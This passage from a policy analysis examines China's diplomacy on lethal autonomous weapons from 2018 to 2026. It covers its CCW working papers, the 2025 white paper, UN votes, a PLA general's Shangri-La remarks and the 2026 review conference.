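The simplest explanation of the differences is that China was deceiving its negotiating partners. Kania comes close to saying this when she writes that China's diplomatic proclamations have contradicted its apparent intentions. Her best evidence is the narrow definition of the banned weapons.

But if China had meant to deceive, it would presumably have tried to hide the conflicting evidence. Instead, the PLA printed it in its official newspaper, and the delegation told campaigners that the ban exempted development. Secret plans may exist that would make the diplomacy look much worse, but the published articles can't reveal them. The public record supports a milder charge, that China was content to look more restrictive than it was.

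Another possibility is that the Foreign Ministry and NDU did not coordinate. The ministry negotiates and NDU trains commanders, so each writes about its own job. This would explain NDU's silence on treaties well. It also fits the judgment of Zhao (2020), a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, that China's arms control specialists are scattered and lack a strong voice, so talks need the top leadership's approval to gain momentum. If the specialists are that weak, their proposals in Geneva might have had little effect on what NDU taught officers.

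That explanation fits Long and Xu less well. They worked at a military university and wrote in detail about the Geneva talks under a project of the military's office for dealing with foreign armed forces. The Defense Ministry also had an expert on the delegation to the 2019 talks. At least some people in the PLA knew what China was proposing and considered it alongside weapons development.

Their paper suggests hedging: China would pursue a treaty on acceptable terms while continuing to develop the weapons in case no treaty was reached. This explains more of the evidence than either alternative. It accounts for the ban on use alone, which is itself a hedge, and for the openness, since there is nothing shameful about taking precautions. Most military powers do the same. However, the clearest statement of this strategy comes from one paper, and a recommendation from two NUDT authors does not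 prove that the government was following the same plan in 2018.

Outsiders would also find it hard to tell hedging from deception. A state that was hedging would accept a treaty limiting its own weapons if its rivals accepted the same limits, while a state that was deceiving would find a reason to refuse. China did not have to choose, because the United States and Russia opposed new law. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, an analysis of Beijing's most recent arms control white paper, predicts that China will take a more active part in future negotiations while protecting its military modernization and avoiding constraints on itself. A government could do all of that for a long time without showing whether it would ever sign a treaty.

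## 2021 to 2026: China's later papers and an NDU general's statement

Between 2021 and 2025 the Chinese government published four main texts on military AI: a position paper, a working paper, a general initiative on AI and a white paper. None is legally binding, even on China, and China asks rather different things of states in each.

China submitted its position paper on regulating military applications of AI to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. The paper covered military AI in general, not only LAWS. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), by China's State Council Information Office, later summarized it as asking for "a prudent and responsible approach to developing and using" the technology. This wording covers development, which China's 2018 offer had left out, but it prohibits nothing, because a state can develop almost any weapon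 and call its approach prudent.

### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons

China was more specific in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), written for the GGE's March and July sessions that year. It proposed sorting autonomous weapons into an "unacceptable" class, which states would prohibit, and an "acceptable" class, which they would regulate. It defined the unacceptable class by the same five traits it had used in 2018 to define LAWS as a whole. Under the 2018 definition, a weapon that lacked one of those traits was arguably outside the discussion. In 2022, China accepted that autonomous weapons outside the unacceptable class need rules too.

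The working paper also supports the strict reading of the list. China again left the list open to additions, but in the next paragraph it proposed prohibiting systems "with all of the five characteristics". It did not discuss weapons with only four.

China describes acceptable weapons as ones that may be highly autonomous but are always under human control, can be suspended at any time, and comply with international humanitarian law. Some weapons could be neither acceptable nor unacceptable under China's definitions. For example, a missile might identify warships accurately and never change its own software, but be impossible to recall after launch. It would fail the test for acceptable weapons because nobody could suspend it, but it wouldn't count as unacceptable either, since it is neither indiscriminate nor self-improving. A ban on everything that fails the test for acceptable weapons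 could reach some missiles already in service, while a ban only on weapons with all five traits of unacceptable weapons would cover almost nothing that exists. The paragraph on prohibition suggests that China meant the narrower ban.

It is less clear whether the ban would cover development. China suggested a legal instrument to prohibit "such weapons systems" but did not list the forbidden acts. It again used the protocol on blinding lasers as its model, which forbids use and transfer but not development. For acceptable weapons, China addressed development only through voluntary measures, urging countries to "enhance self-restraint on research and development activities" and to train the people who develop and use the weapons.

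Under China's 2022 proposal, each country would also choose its own measures for regulating acceptable weapons, which would include most autonomous weapons. This is odd because China had dismissed national legal reviews in 2016 as too varied and non-binding to solve the problem, and national measures have the same weaknesses.

The working paper is also more favorable to the weapons than the 2016 paper was. China called LAWS a possible "tool to maintain national security" as well as a humanitarian concern, and warned that general prohibitions might undermine countries' legitimate defense. It wanted the talks to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from weapons aimed at people. It also wanted to leave out drones that fly themselves but only collect intelligence. These distinctions are reasonable, but each could also be used to justify exempting a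 weapon.

### The 2023 initiative and the 2025 white paper

China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative, which covers both civilian and military AI, in October 2023. The white paper summarizes the initiative's military content in the same sentence as the 2021 position paper, with the same appeal to "all countries, especially major countries" for prudence. The initiative therefore seems to have added little on military matters. It mentions development as well as use, and it is not binding.

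The State Council Information Office published the white paper on 27 November 2025. In it, the government insisted that humans be responsible for military uses of AI and keep control of the weapons involved "to prevent unauthorized actions". Preventing such actions is a commander's concern, and it fits the Party's wish for absolute command over the armed forces. The government also wrote that people rather than weapons should decide the outcome of a war, an idea many PLA authors had used to argue for keeping humans in command.

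The white paper discusses military AI development mainly to defend China's own. The government promised that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", then added that it "advances its military intelligence" according to its defense needs and global military trends. "Military intelligence" is probably a loose translation of military intelligentization, not a reference to spying.

In the passage on military AI, the government supported only an international mechanism and "a governance framework based on broad consensus". The passage does not propose a ban on any weapon, and it does not mention the five traits or a treaty on LAWS. The government was more demanding on other subjects, calling a binding agreement "the fundamental solution" to an arms race in outer space and seeking a binding protocol with verification for biological weapons. Still, China had not dropped the idea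 of a treaty on LAWS. Its delegation had told a UN committee only a month earlier that it supported one once conditions were mature.

China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW's annual meeting, bears the same date as the white paper. In it, China called the CCW the most appropriate forum for LAWS and supported the GGE in "continuing its discussions", but did not ask for negotiations. China also backed "a balanced approach to legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns", much as it had in 2022. It has therefore been fairly open that it does not intend to always put humanitarian concerns first.

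### Mako's criticism

Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, argued in March 2026 that China gives up very little under this balance. In his article for the Lieber Institute, he points out that a weapon must have all five traits to meet the test, so supervised autonomy remains unrestricted, including weapons with a person only on the loop. China is developing many such weapons, according to Mako, and it kept the same threshold in its contributions to the GGE through 2025.

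Mako worries that a weapon can pass China's test and still break the law in practice. It might fail to distinguish civilians from combatants in a crowded street, or miscalculate how much harm an attack would do. Responsibility would also be harder to establish, because the human supervisor may have had little to do with the decision. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires China to review new weapons, but China discloses very little about how it does so. Mako acknowledges that other major powers are similarly secretive.

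He is right about the ban, but the 2022 paper is stricter about acceptable weapons than his summary suggests. A weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants would fail China's own description of an acceptable system. But the government that built the weapon would also decide whether it met that description. China might have answered much of Mako's criticism by proposing some outside check, without lowering the threshold for a ban.

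China wrote openly that acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous, so its allowance for supervised autonomy is not a hidden loophole. Other governments also want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In September 2025, 39 states called for immediate negotiations on an instrument that would do this. They would prohibit, for example, systems that lack human control appropriate to the context. That ban could cover a weapon with a working off switch if its operator had too little time or information to use it sensibly. China would treat the same weapon as acceptable, or at least not ban it.

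China's support for a treaty "when conditions are ripe", a phrase from a 2024 statement, is also unclear. Mako takes it to mean that states must first agree on definitions and on what the treaty would cover. China has asked for a definition since 2016, and it is reasonable to want one before a treaty. But because the CCW works by consensus, China can itself block the agreement on definitions and scope that it is waiting for.

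That condition came closer to being met in September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining LAWS, according to an AFP report in Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text is not binding, and the treaty advocate Magnus Løvold called the expert group's report that month heavily watered down. Even so, the agreement made it harder for China to argue that states had no common starting point.

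### Votes at the United Nations

China's votes in the UN General Assembly also test its support for new law, because no state has a veto there. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. China abstained in 2023, as Computer Weekly reported, while Russia and India voted against. China abstained again in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024).

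On 6 November 2025 the committee asked the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations. The vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted no. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the tally accompanying the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

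China's preference for the CCW does not fully explain its abstention, because the resolution called on the CCW to do the work. China may have objected to the timetable or to other wording. Abstaining also fits its view that conditions were not yet ripe, and it allowed China to side with neither the majority nor the opponents.

The committee went further on 29 October 2026, calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports 163 votes in favor, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. China was not among them, but Løvold does not say whether it voted in favor, abstained or was absent. A vote in favor would be a change from the previous three years.

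### Meng Xiangqing in Singapore

On 30 May 2026, Major General Meng Xiangqing, the NDU professor who led the Chinese delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, took a broader position than the government had in its papers. Much of his prepared speech, given at a session on threats to strategic stability, concerned nuclear weapons and the postwar international order, but he also warned against a "rules vacuum" in the military use of new technologies. Jiang (2026), in *Major powers urged to guard strategic stability*, quotes him as saying that control over war and its weapons must be "firmly kept in human hands". He added that letting algorithms decide matters of life and death could very likely cause people to lose control of the technology. He mentioned China's position paper and supported a binding international instrument when conditions are ripe.

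Meng went further in the discussion that followed the speeches. 郭 and 苏 (2026) give the fullest account in *解放军专家学者代表团团长谈AI发展*, a report for the Party-run newspaper *Global Times*. Meng said that every major invention in history had brought great progress but could also bring disaster. He said recent wars had shown the influence of AI and its military use was becoming more dangerous, citing the large role that AI models now play in wartime decisions. He said China insists on human authority over a weapon's final decision and opposes developing and using lethal intelligent weapons that lack human control. The Chinese report also includes a warning from his speech, omitted by Jiang, that scenes from the film *The Terminator* could become real.

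Meng opposed development as well as use, whereas the 2018 offer had covered only use. He also described the weapons by one trait, the lack of human control, while the government's papers list five. Taken literally, his statement would cover the missile that nobody can call back after launch, which fits neither of the 2022 paper's two classes.

The Chinese phrase attributed to Meng refers to weapons that lack the capacity for human control, so it may not cover a drone that its crew could call back, even if they never do. Meng did not propose a treaty clause on development or say that the PLA had stopped any program. *Global Times* reported the remark without quotation marks, so his exact words are uncertain. But it put the remark in its headline, which suggests that its editors did not consider it a mistake.

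Jiang's English report for *China Daily* omits the line on development. The report covers only the prepared speech, so the omission is weak evidence that anyone wanted to play the line down.

The closest wording in the government's papers is the 2022 appeal for self-restraint in research and development, which is much weaker than opposition. The Defense Ministry had also discussed human control two months before Meng spoke. On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked its spokesperson about American forces using AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran, and about reports that the US Department of War wanted technology companies to allow unrestricted military use. The spokesperson replied that people must control all relevant weapon systems, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). The spokesperson also criticized giving algorithms the power to determine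 life and death, in terms very close to Meng's. But the ministry was criticizing American conduct and did not oppose developing uncontrolled weapons.

The Foreign Ministry did not adopt Meng's line that autumn either, judging by China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). On 8 October Sun Xiaobo, who heads the ministry's arms control department, gave the First Committee four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. Sun said that "relevant weapons systems must remain under human control". Differentiated regulation sounds like the 2022 plan to treat each class of weapon differently.

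The distinction between use and development exists so that a state can build weapons nobody can control, either to test them or to hold them in case an enemy uses them first. Meng's remark therefore seems to go beyond the official position, though one could argue that it only states what that position implies, since there is little point in developing a weapon that must stay under human control if nobody can control it. Mako had predicted in March that Beijing's stance would not change markedly in 2026. Meng's remark is the clearest sign of movement since then, but no government text supports it, so it is better evidence of what an NDU general may say abroad than of what China would sign.

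### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference gave China a chance to act on its position. Before the conference opened, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed a mandate to negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years. Seven states, not including China, had wanted a draft in 2027: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

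Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November. By Thursday evening delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Supporters of a treaty then offered concessions, including an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Early on Saturday 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

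Løvold regards this as a victory for Russia and the United States, since either can veto a later move toward binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). But she accepted that it could be viewed positively or negatively, because the Secretary-General had hoped for a binding deal that year.

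It is unclear what China said at the conference. Neither Løvold nor the Associated Press story that ABC News carried mentions a Chinese statement, and no text of one has turned up. The delegation may still have spoken, because much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. The result suits the position China had published a year earlier, because the talks stay in the CCW, continue by consensus and commit nobody to a binding treaty. Russia and the United States resisted stronger wording, so China did not need to object in public, whatever its delegates wanted.
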